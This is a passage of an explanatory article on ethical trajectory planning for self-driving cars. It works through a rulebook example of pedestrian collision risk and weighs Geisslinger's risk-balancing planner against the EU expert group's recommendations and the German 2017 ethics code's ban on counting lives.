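In one example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 25 metres from pedestrians on the pavement. Slowing down makes them more likely to step out, because they may think the car is giving way. The rulebook measures a collision by the square of the speed at impact.

| Action | Chance that someone steps out | Squared speed at impact | Expected value |
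|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 metre out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks first, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and comfort. If designers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, keeping the same speed is best because it breaks no other rule. Otherwise, the car should brake hard, or leave its lane if designers tolerate a deviation of 1 metre. Slowing gently has an expected value nearly eight times as high as keeping the same speed, but it can still come first if designers look at the worst case and set the threshold between 175 and 225. The ranking makes the reasons for a choice easier to explain, but designers still make many of the trade-offs by setting thresholds, as they do by setting weights in the Munich planner.

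The example was inspired by an incident in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road. The example has no oncoming traffic, so leaving the lane endangers nobody. If another car were approaching, "avoid collisions" would cover both the pedestrian and the people in that car, and designers would still need a rule for weighing the pedestrian's safety against theirs.

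### European guidance

An expert group advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that manufacturers manage risk with "shared ethical principles", and treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. It also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected to a similar level as other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues describe their trajectory planner as the first ethical one in line with all 20 of the group's recommendations. The design fits the recommendations on risk well, but others cover privacy, which a trajectory planner can't guarantee. The planner reduced the risks to pedestrians and cyclists, but they still faced higher risks than the people in the car.

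The German ethics code of 2017 is harder to satisfy. It supports balancing risks, and the planner follows it by putting people before property and ignoring personal characteristics. But according to Geisslinger, the code also forbids counting human lives against each other or sacrificing bystanders. Suppose every available trajectory is certain to kill either one bystander or two cyclists who have broken no rule, while the car's passengers are safe. The planner would kill the bystander, because that gives a lower average risk (0.25 instead of 0.5) and less inequality (0.5 instead of 0.67), while the greatest harm is the same.

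Its defenders could reply that such certainty almost never occurs on the road. However, the formula has no threshold at which balancing risks becomes counting lives, so it ranks the options the same way when the probabilities are 10% or 1%. The car also cannot avoid the problem by keeping to its original course, as the driver of a runaway trolley might. In a 2021 paper that preceded the planner, Geisslinger and four co-authors point out that a self-driving car has no default course, because it actively computes every trajectory. To respect the ban, developers would have to add a separate constraint that protects bystanders and define who counts as a bystander.
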